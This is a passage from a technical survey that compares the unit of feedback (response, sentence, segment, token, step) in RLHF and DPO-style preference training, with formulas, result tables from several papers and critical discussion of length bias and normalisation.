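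The entropy $H$ is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. With the cutoff $c = 1.75$, a boundary falls where the uncertainty exceeds that of an even choice among about six tokens, assuming natural logarithms. After "they nurse their", the word "young" is easy to predict and stays in the same segment. After a full stop, almost anything could follow. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 gave segments that averaged roughly 10 to 22 tokens. (Some work on mathematical reasoning also places boundaries by entropy.)

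Next, a reward model $r$ scores each segment, and the average of these scores stands in for the score of the response:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the segment, $s_t$ is the prompt and everything before the segment, and $T$ is the number of segments. The loss is the usual preference loss, so no one has to label individual segments. Yin and colleagues chose the average after reading examples in which the preferred response seemed better on average, and they expect other datasets to need other rules.

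PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, which can bias it towards longer or shorter answers. Adding a constant $b$ to every segment's reward raises both answers' average rewards by $b$ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the preference data cannot determine $b$. But it raises the sum for an answer with $T$ segments by $bT$, so a positive $b$ favours longer answers and a negative $b$ favours shorter ones. Normalisation removes this ambiguity by setting how much to subtract from each segment's reward.

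The ordinary approach subtracts one mean and divides by one standard deviation. Yin and colleagues found that opening phrases such as greetings tend to get low scores because they carry little information, so this approach gave them strongly negative rewards and discouraged the model from being polite. Their alternative depends on the segment's relative position $p = t/T$:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

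They fitted these lines to the scores of 60,000 examples from the preference data, so that each segment is compared with others at a similar position, such as openings or conclusions. Finally, they divide each segment's normalised reward evenly among its tokens and train the model with ordinary PPO.

### What the comparison found

In their main test, Yin and colleagues used Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained a separate reward model for each unit. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures the win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the response to a reference answer. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if length had no influence. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, and Yin and colleagues report its win rate without length control.

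| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 |
| Response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 |
| "Sentence" | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 |
| Entropy segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 |
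| Response reward model, used on segments | 14.39% | 6.46% | 691 | 11.1% | 308 |
| Segment reward model, used on whole responses | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 | 30.9% | 620 |

The "sentences" in this test are closer to clauses, because the program cuts at commas, semicolons and colons as well as at full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and line breaks. For example, "They lay eggs, and they nurse their young" becomes two units. Wu and colleagues used nearly the same rule for sub-sentences. Many clauses are also about as long as an entropy segment, so the gap between these two rows may reflect where the boundaries fall more than how large the pieces are.

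Performance did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the unit rewarded. Clause rewards produced the longest answers. Compared with response rewards, they raised the raw win rate by almost four points but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.5 points. Token rewards had the opposite effect, with shorter answers, a lower raw win rate and a slightly higher length-controlled win rate.

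Entropy segments also beat response rewards on two other models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.39% to 26.19% on Phi3.1-mini and from 21.20% to 25.11% on Llama-3-8B, with token rewards in between at 22.48% and 23.84%. The segment gain appeared in all three models, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but each comparison still tests the whole method, including the new reward model and normalisation.

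In one of the two mismatched versions, a reward model that had learned only from complete responses scored segments. Answers shrank to 691 characters, less than half their length before training, probably because such a model gives low scores to text that stops in the middle. If each unfinished piece adds a negative reward to the total, the policy earns the most reward by finishing quickly. The successful run used the same unit, so a finer unit doesn't help if the reward model can't score it reliably.

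The opposite version kept the segment reward model but gave PPO only its average score for the response. It performed almost exactly like ordinary response rewards. Replacing that single reward with segment rewards from the same model raised the length-controlled rate from 27.15% to 31.05%. This comparison is the most informative in the table about the effect of the reward's unit during PPO, but it also changes more than the unit. The single reward was an average, while the segment rewards add up to a sum, and the normalisation differed.

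### Small changes of scale with large effects

Yin and colleagues also kept the segments and reward model fixed and changed how PPO received the rewards:

| Version of the segment method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 24.10% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| One mean and deviation from all segments | 17.34% | 22.11% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
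| One mean and deviation from last segments only | 20.30% | 24.72% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Reward on one token, zero on the rest | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Full segment reward on every token | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% |

Normalisation matters more here than the unit. The full method gains 4 points over response rewards, but with any of the simpler normalisers it loses between 7 and 10. Someone who tried segment rewards with only a standard normaliser would have concluded that they make the model worse. The argument about the constant $b$ explains why the normaliser can have such a large effect, but it doesn't predict which version will write the longest answers.

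The last two rows concern interpolation, the way a segment's reward spreads over its tokens. Giving every token the full reward changes the goal, because a segment of 15 tokens with a reward of −0.4 then subtracts 6 from the total instead of 0.4. Long, poor segments are therefore heavily penalized. The answers got shorter, at 1,795 characters.

Putting a segment's reward on one token, instead of splitting it evenly across the segment, leaves the total unchanged, yet answers grew by about 400 characters, to 2,666. Yin and colleagues suggest that the zeros on the other tokens dilute strongly negative rewards that would otherwise discourage long text. Because the total is the same, this dilution could act only through the way PPO estimates advantages during training. Differences between single training runs may also play a part. By comparison, replacing response rewards with the full segment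 method changed length by 93 characters.

### Sentence rewards that add up to a preference

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, worked with real sentences, which they found with a trained segmentation model because full stops also occur in decimals and computer code. Each sentence's reward is the change it makes to the score of the text so far, $\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}$. The score of a response is a weighted sum of these changes:

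$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i\,(\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1})$$

If the weights are equal, the intermediate scores cancel, and training on preferences produces an ordinary response-level reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the reward model learn the weights through attention, which compares each partial text with the complete response and gives more weight to closer matches.

Unequal weights change what the policy optimises. In the whale example, the three sentences changed the score by +0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. Equal weights of one third give −0.1. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give −0.02, so giving the conclusion the most weight almost removes the overall penalty for the false sentence. Because the weights depend on the complete response, a policy could raise its reward by writing an ending that shifts weight away from an earlier mistake.

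The new reward model picked the preferred response more often than a response-level model did, by 2.7 percentage points on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. That improvement concerns whole responses, so some of any later gain may come from better scores instead of finer rewards. Qiu and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in several ways and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the results. The table gives the win rate of the policy with sentence rewards against each alternative:

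| Alternative | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Response reward model, one reward at the end | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token reward model, token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Response reward model, rewards split by sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence reward model, one reward at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

The sentence-level policy's win rate against the ordinary response-level method falls from 58.5% to 51.4% after correcting for the judge's preference for length. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is indistinguishable from a tie. Three other versions of the sentence reward model, which had no special token to mark sentence ends, had length-corrected win rates between 49.8% and 52.2% against the same method. Length therefore accounts for most or all of the advantage over response rewards. The same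 correction raises the win rate against token rewards from 53.4% to 62.8%, which suggests that the token-level policy wrote longer answers.

The row with the sentence reward model and one reward at the end is more useful for judging the unit, because both policies use the same scorer and the same total reward. Giving the reward sentence by sentence won 53.4% of comparisons after length control, and the measured reward rose faster during training. The two methods have nearly the same expected update, apart from the effect of later text on earlier weights, so a small gain from faster learning is plausible. However, 53.4% is less than two standard errors above a tie, and Qiu and colleagues used only one random seed.

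When the response-level model's score was split by sentence, the resulting policy lost to the one trained with sentence rewards almost as often as the untrained model did. The training goal was still the ordinary one, because the differences in score between successive prefixes add up to the final score whichever scorer supplies them. Noise in the intermediate scores probably caused the poor result, since the reward model had never learned to score unfinished answers.

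The same rule worked with a whole-text scorer in the detoxification experiment. Scores for unfinished text are informative there because half a comment can already be toxic, but an unfinished answer to a question may look poor simply because the rest is missing.

### Dividing the credit and leaving the reward model alone

S2T-RLHF, the sentence-then-token method of Chen and colleagues, measures how much each sentence matters by deleting one word from it and rescoring the whole response. The method tries up to three separate deletions per sentence. The reward model therefore always scores a nearly complete answer, which avoids the problem of unfinished text.

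In practice the method does not calculate a separate advantage for each sentence. It starts from the response's advantage $A$ and multiplies it by a weight for each token:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\big(w_t/\bar w\big)\Big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the credit, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ (not the $\lambda$ in PPO) controls how unequal the weights can be. The clipping limits extreme weights. Because the shares are never negative, weighting never changes the sign of $A$. If the whale answer has an advantage of −1, "lay eggs" might get −1.5 and "A whale is a mammal" −0.7, so the true sentence is still penalized.

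The shares also reflect how strongly the score depends on each sentence, regardless of whether it helped or hurt. When the sentences have unrelated effects, solving the method's equations gives each one a share proportional to the size of its effect. The best sentence in a poor answer can therefore take the largest penalty. This sentence-level feedback is more limited than a label that distinguishes good sentences from bad ones.

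Chen and colleagues tested the stages separately with a 9-billion-parameter policy. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method beat the version with only sentence weights by 54.5% to 35.4%, the version with only token weights by about 49% to 42%, and ordinary RLHF by about 53% to 37%. Sentence weights alone thus show no clear advantage over a single response-level reward on this measure. With a reward model as judge, the full method's margins over ordinary RLHF and over sentence weights shrank, while its margin over token weights grew slightly, so the sentence-only version, rather than the token-only one, came closer to the full method.

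The evidence is mixed for their main claim, that sentence weights make training more stable. Early in training, the average change in the PPO objective between checkpoints was 0.0113 for ordinary RLHF, 0.0013 for sentence weights and 0.0010 for the full method, but the reported spreads, between 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than the averages. Later in training, the policy with only token weights drifted furthest from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.0090, against 0.0062 for sentence weights and 0.0052 for ordinary RLHF. This supports the concern that very fine-grained credit amplifies noise, but the full method also reached a KL divergence of 0.0084 and won the preference tests.

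Token rewards can also come from corrections. Qiu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model rewrites a response, and each token's reward depends on whether the rewrite changes it. If the rewrite replaces "lay eggs" with "bear live calves", only the false words are penalised. This precision depends on a judgement beyond the preference, because the rewrite also supplies the right answer. Yin and colleagues note that a related method, which limits rewrites to minimal edits, needs an additional dataset of corrected wrong solutions.

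Edits are less suited to omissions, because inserting a missing fact changes none of the existing tokens. Wu and colleagues also asked their annotators for minimal corrections, but used them to train the completeness model. They checked which passage sentences a corrected answer drew on, then turned the edits into labels on whole responses by ranking sampled answers on how well they covered the same sentences.

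*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups neighbouring tokens into "macro actions" and computes one value estimate, one advantage and one importance ratio for each group. The importance ratio is the product of the ratios of the group's tokens. The labels and the reward stay the same, and the policy still generates one token at a time. The method is ordinary PPO when each group is a single token, and close to GRPO when one group covers the whole response.

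Chai and colleagues tried several ways to group tokens: a fixed number of tokens, random lengths of 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, phrases from a grammatical parser, and boundaries based on how predictable the tokens were. The fixed number worked best. This is evidence against the common argument that sentences or phrases help because they carry complete meanings, since a fixed count often splits a phrase. Shorter decision sequences may explain more of the benefit in this case. Complete meanings may still matter for reward models, which have to score what a segment says.

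The policies reached the same reward as ordinary PPO 1.7 to 2 times faster. The researchers report gains of up to 30% in summarisation and programming, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering. Faster growth in reward shows that the policy learns to score well on its reward model sooner, but not that people prefer its text. The win rates that address preference come from only 50 examples per task, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

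### Length, tuning and the choice of benchmark

Answer length explains much of the variation in scores on benchmarks that don't correct for it. Yin and colleagues report twelve versions of Phi3-mini across the experiments above. The correlation between the versions' average answer length and their win rate on Arena-Hard is 0.94, or 0.82 without the version whose answers collapsed. The version that put each segment's reward on one token had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard and wrote the longest answers, but it scored five points below the full method on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

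Length does not fully explain the full segment method's win rate. A straight line fitted to the eleven remaining versions predicts a win rate of about 30% for answers of the same length, but the actual rate was 34%. On Arena-Hard, the full method also won more often than the response-level version, even though its answers were shorter.

The effect of tuning is harder to measure. Yin and colleagues tuned their baselines as well, but the segment method had an additional setting, the entropy cutoff. They tried four cutoffs and reported the results on the same benchmarks. The lowest, 1.5, produced finer segments and a weaker model. They also used a slightly looser clipping limit on the value model for segment and token rewards than for response rewards. These differences may not explain a four-point gain, but the much larger effect of normalisation shows how sensitive these systems are to choices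 not necessarily tied to the unit.

Tests with fixed answers avoid the judge's bias toward long text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Phi3-mini solved 81.6% before PPO. Response rewards lowered this to 77.8%, while clause, segment and token rewards raised it to 84.1%, 86.7% and 87.3%. When PPO received the average of the segment scores as a single reward, Phi3-mini solved only 78.6%, so the gain on these problems depended on how PPO used the scores. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, response rewards left the score at 64.76%, while token and segment rewards both lowered it to 62.71%. Averaged over six tests with fixed answers, scores for the four units differed by only 0.7 points.

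## Preference pairs compared by token, sentence or step: DPO and its variants

DPO has no separate reward that a developer could move from the end of a response to the end of each sentence. Finer feedback has to enter another way: through the text in each pair, the weight of each token in the loss, or the rule that combines the token terms. Written out token by token, ordinary DPO's score for a response is

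$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each update then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s(y_l)-s(y_w)\big)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big]$$

(omitting each token's context for brevity). The factor in front, which every token shares, shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses.

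The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one does so faster. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that theoretical analyses found DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why preferred responses can also become less likely. Developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference. For text drawn from that reference, the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average score of text like the preferred responses, and the lost probability goes to other text.

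### DPO as an implicit reward for each token

Rafailov and colleagues interpret each term of the sum as a reward for one token. If training cuts the probability of "eggs" from 20% to 2% and $\beta = 0.1$, the word's reward is $0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.23$. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, they show that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

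Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $r$ is a token-level reward that explains the preferences. $V^*$ is the expected remaining reward under the best policy, minus the KL penalty. The difference in $V^*$ is a potential-based shaping term, so the implicit rewards produce the same preferences and the same best policy as $r$. In principle, DPO can therefore use labels on whole responses to learn a goal that depends on individual tokens.

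This does not guarantee that the lowest score falls on the mistake. Penalising "eggs" immediately leads to the same best policy, and so the same token scores, as applying the same penalty after the last word. Each score measures how a token changes the prospects for the whole response, so a true opening that often leads to errors can score badly. The result also assumes that training has reached the optimum. Before then, one pair constrains only the difference between the two responses' total scores. Raising the score of "Whales" by 0.1 and lowering that of "eggs" by 0.1 would leave the loss on that pair unchanged.

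The evidence that DPO finds the right tokens in practice is mostly anecdotal. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job interview, they then changed the offer from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". Both errors stood out in the token scores, while the other scores barely moved. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution, reporting that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training overlapped only partly with those at the end. When tokens were ranked by the weights that its own method learns, the overlap between the top fifth early in training and the top fifth at the end was 33.6%.

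### Token-level penalties and weights

TDPO, the method of Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, addresses how far the model drifts from its starting point. They found that under ordinary DPO it drifts faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their first version of the loss subtracts the difference in drift:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\beta\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

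$$D(y)=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The term $D$ compares the two models' full predictions at every position, which is why the method is called "token-level". Each preference label still covers a pair of responses, and nobody judges individual tokens. On the chat benchmarks in *TGDPO* (2025), TDPO scored very close to DPO.

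*TIS-DPO* (2024) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight $w_t$ (and adds a similarly weighted divergence term):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^w s_t^w - \sum_t w_t^l s_t^l - \dots\Big), \qquad w_t = k\exp\Big(\mu\,\text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^{+}(y_t)}{\pi^{-}(y_t)},L,U\Big)\Big)$$

Here $s_t$ is one token's term in the DPO score. The weights come from two auxiliary models, one biased towards high-reward tokens ($\pi^+$) and one towards low-reward tokens ($\pi^-$). Suppose "eggs" appears in a preferred answer, and $\pi^+$ gives it a probability of 1% while $\pi^-$ gives it 10%. With $k=\mu=1$, its weight is 0.10, or 0.37 if the clamp stops the logarithm at −1. The weight is always positive, so training still makes the false word more likely, but less strongly.

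The source of the token scores can matter more than their unit. *TGDPO* guides DPO with token rewards from an already trained model. In one comparison, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.8 to 26.9 when the token rewards came from a model trained with SimPO, another preference method, instead of one trained with DPO.

### Masking sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use sentence labels to decide which parts of a pair the model learns from. With $s_i(y)$ as the sum of the token terms in sentence $i$, the loss keeps only true sentences from the preferred answer and false ones from the rejected answer:

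$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{true}} s_i(y_w)-\sum_{j\ \text{false}} s_j(y_l)\Big)$$

Suppose the whale answer, in which two of the three sentences are true, is preferred to "Whales live in the sea. They breathe through gills. They are fish."

| Answer | Sentence | Label | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Whales breathe air | True | Up | Up |
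| Preferred | They lay eggs, and they nurse their young | False | **Up** | No push |
| Preferred | A whale is a mammal | True | Up | Up |
| Rejected | Whales live in the sea | True | **Down** | No push |
| Rejected | They breathe through gills | False | Down | Down |
| Rejected | They are fish | False | Down | Down |

The bold entries mark the sentences that ordinary DPO pushes the wrong way. Mask-DPO ignores these sentences rather than pushing them the other way, so it doesn't penalise "They lay eggs". It also stops reinforcing "they nurse their young", because that clause shares a sentence with the error. Only 15 of the pair's 28 words still count, so the log-probability of each has to change almost twice as much, on average, to produce the same gap in score. A smaller $\beta$ would have a similar effect.

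Gu and colleagues built their training data by sampling 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 8,046 questions. An annotation model, ANAH-v2, judged whether each sentence was true. For each question, the answer with the highest share of true sentences became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. They tested the trained model on 177 questions about new topics, using both ANAH-v2 and FactScore, a separate measure that counts individual facts.

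| | True sentences | False sentences | Share true | FactScore | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% | 5.3 |
| DPO on the same data | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% | 3.7 |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% | 4.0 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the mask fairly well, because the pairs and the annotator stay the same. On both measures, about two-thirds of the total improvement came from choosing pairs by factuality and one-third from the mask. The comparison lacks a control with a random mask of the same size, similar to the shuffled weights in the household-task experiment. That control would show whether the benefit comes from masking the right sentences.

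Both methods made answers shorter. Ordinary DPO improved its score almost entirely by removing false sentences, while Mask-DPO also produced more true ones. The extra sentences may contain little information, however, because sentences that ANAH-v2 labels "no facts" count as true. The number of correct facts per answer, as measured by FactScore, hardly changed. It was 5.95 before training, 5.71 with DPO and 5.90 with Mask-DPO. On a separate biography test, Mask-DPO improved accuracy by cutting false facts per answer from 31.6 to 15.2, but true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

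Gu and colleagues also compared other methods on the same task:

| Method | What it adds to DPO | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | A penalty if the preferred response becomes less likely | 593 | 291 | 67.1% |
| TDPO | Token-level control of drift | 704 | 284 | 71.0% |
| Mask-DPO | Sentence mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

Mask-DPO has the highest share of true sentences, but TDPO has more true sentences and a larger surplus of true over false ones (420 against 386). Which method looks better therefore depends on whether the score is an average or a sum. A finer unit did not make up for poor labels in a fourth method, SePO, which selects tokens with a reward model that had not learned this task. Its reported share of true sentences was only 58.5%, and its printed sentence counts imply an even lower figure, 29%.

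Data choices changed the results as much as the mask did. In Gu and colleagues' tests, FactTune, which also uses ordinary DPO but ranks whole responses by FactScore, produced 56.8% true sentences, nearly 12 points lower than ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's rankings. Mask-DPO reached only 59.4% when another model wrote the training answers. It fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model, when the prompts for the preferred answers included a reference document and those for the rejected answers did not. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.75 left the share almost unchanged at 76.0%, but lengthened answers from 4.0 to 5.4 sentences. Differences in length between the methods may therefore have little to do with the unit of feedback.

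### Pairs that split at the first wrong step

Step-DPO, introduced by Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compares two possible next steps after the same correct beginning $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x,c)}\Big)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct steps moved into the prompt. Those steps would contribute no net gradient even if they stayed in the responses, because an identical beginning adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. The finer unit therefore comes from how the researchers build the pairs.

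To build preference pairs, Lai and colleagues had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. A person or GPT-4 then found the first error in each solution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a process reward model to find the error instead. The original model continued several times from the last correct step, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the preferred step. In one example, the task is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The model correctly works out that $x$ must leave the same remainder as −2505, but then claims that −2505 + 12 × 210 is 30, when it is 15. The preferred step divides by 12 and finds the right answer, 3.

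With 5,000 training pairs for each method, accuracy on MATH, a set of 5,000 test problems, was as follows:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between the methods is weak evidence for the smaller model and somewhat stronger evidence for the larger one. Who wrote the preferred step mattered about as much as the unit of feedback. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, Step-DPO reached only 55.1% on the smaller model. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the model assigns to GPT-4's text, which makes that text hard to learn from.

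*GPO* (2025) proves that if both steps in a pair come from the reference model and the labels follow their true advantages $A$, the best policy maximises the log-likelihood of steps weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the expected reward by 0.2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.14. The theorem doesn't cover corrections written by GPT-4, because they don't come from the reference model.

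Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, compared three units on four models. Their own method weights every step of both solutions, using a process reward model that learned only from final answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
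| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Ordinary DPO fell to 20.0% on Qwen2-7B, whereas Lai and colleagues got 55.0% from it on the same fine-tuned model. The unit of feedback was the same both times, so the 35-point difference must come from the data or the training settings. Outperforming the 20.0% baseline is therefore weak evidence that step labels help.

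Nor does the gain over Step-DPO isolate the unit. Full-Step-DPO used the same problems but built its own pairs, sixteen per problem. Its step weights add up to 1 in each solution:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(preferred)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

Xu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, and the step scores $r_i$ lie between 0 and 1, so no step gets more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. The method favours some steps only mildly, but it also normalises by the number of steps, so a step in a ten-step solution gets, on average, half the weight of a step in a five-step one.

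These comparisons measure accuracy but not length, which is also worth measuring because the preferred step in the worked example is much longer than the rejected one. If correct steps are usually longer, the model could learn to write longer steps as well as better ones.

RLHF-V, a method for models that describe images, uses corrected spans instead of steps. Annotators rewrite only the false parts of a description, and the corrected version becomes the preferred response. Before comparing the two versions, the method replaces each log-probability with a weighted average over unchanged tokens $U$ and changed tokens $C$:

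$$\frac{1}{|U|+\gamma|C|}\Big(\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi(y_t)+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t)\Big), \qquad \gamma>1$$

If an annotator changes "lay eggs" to "bear calves", the words before the change cancel and the changed words count most. The later words do not cancel exactly, because their probabilities depend on the text before them. The annotator supplies the correct text as well as the location of the error, so the method changes both the unit of feedback and the information in the label.

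### Sums, averages and length

Because DPO sums over tokens, a response's length affects its reward. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred score rises by $2\beta$ and the rejected one by $\beta$, so the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which content is better.

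SimPO replaces the sum with an average per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

With SimPO's averaging, the same change of 0.01 per token leaves the gap unchanged. SimPO changes the normalisation, but the label still covers a pair of whole responses, and every token in a response still gets the same weight. (A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning when averaging over tokens.) SimPO also removes the reference model and requires a minimum gap $\gamma$, so a comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

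Rafailov and colleagues searched for high-probability text from a DPO model, which their theory equates with searching for high reward. Keeping five candidate continuations at a time raised win rates by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, however, DPO shortened answers by 30%, probably because Gu and colleagues chose pairs by the share of true sentences, and a model can raise that share by leaving out doubtful sentences.

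### Better labels on whole responses

F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keeps the whole response as its unit and improves the label. GPT-4o-mini marks each response as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then demands a larger gap for pairs that differ in factuality:

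$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\beta\lambda(h_l-h_w)\big)$$

The margin makes the feedback stronger but not more local. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda=100$, so the required gap is 10 if $\beta=0.1$. In ordinary DPO, the push on a pair starts at half its maximum and has dropped to 5% of the maximum once the gap reaches 3. With the margin, the push starts near its maximum and is still above 99% of it at a gap of 3.

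They tested the two changes separately on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging their results gives these hallucination rates, which are the shares of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

| Version | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2% |
| DPO | 20.0% |
| DPO with swapped labels | 16.3% |
| DPO with the margin | 13.1% |
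| F-DPO (both) | 7.9% |

Developers therefore don't need sentence labels to reduce hallucinations substantially. The experiment has no Mask-DPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether sentence labels would reduce them further. The training pairs may also carry finer information than their labels suggest, because some rejected responses are correct answers rewritten with two or three errors inserted. When a rewrite keeps the original opening, that text cancels out of the loss, as the shared beginning does in Step-DPO.

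The improvement was much smaller on AlpacaEval's prompts. F-DPO scored higher than DPO on factuality for only four of seven models, and the differences ranged from −0.14 to +0.42 on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, although its grades correlated well with human grades ($r = 0.8$).

The whole-response label has one advantage over a sentence mask, which is that it can penalise omissions. Mask-DPO can only include or exclude sentences that the model has already written. The labelling prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to mark a response as hallucinated if it is vague or lacks critical facts, although this stretches the meaning of "hallucinated".

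## The unit over which the update is computed

Even when a judge gives each response a single score, researchers have to choose the units over which the algorithm averages the loss and computes and clips the importance ratio. Unlike segment rewards in RLHF, these choices need no new labels or reward model, so researchers can change them without changing the feedback.

### Dividing by the length of the response

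GRPO's average within each response divides every token's weight by the length of the response. Suppose a model samples four answers to one question, two right and two wrong, with advantages of +1 and −1. The table gives the weight on each token's gradient, in ten-thousandths, under GRPO and two alternatives:

| Answer | Tokens | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +12.5 | +5.0 | +1.25 |
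| Right | 700 | +3.6 | +5.0 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 100 | −25.0 | −5.0 | −1.25 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −1.25 |

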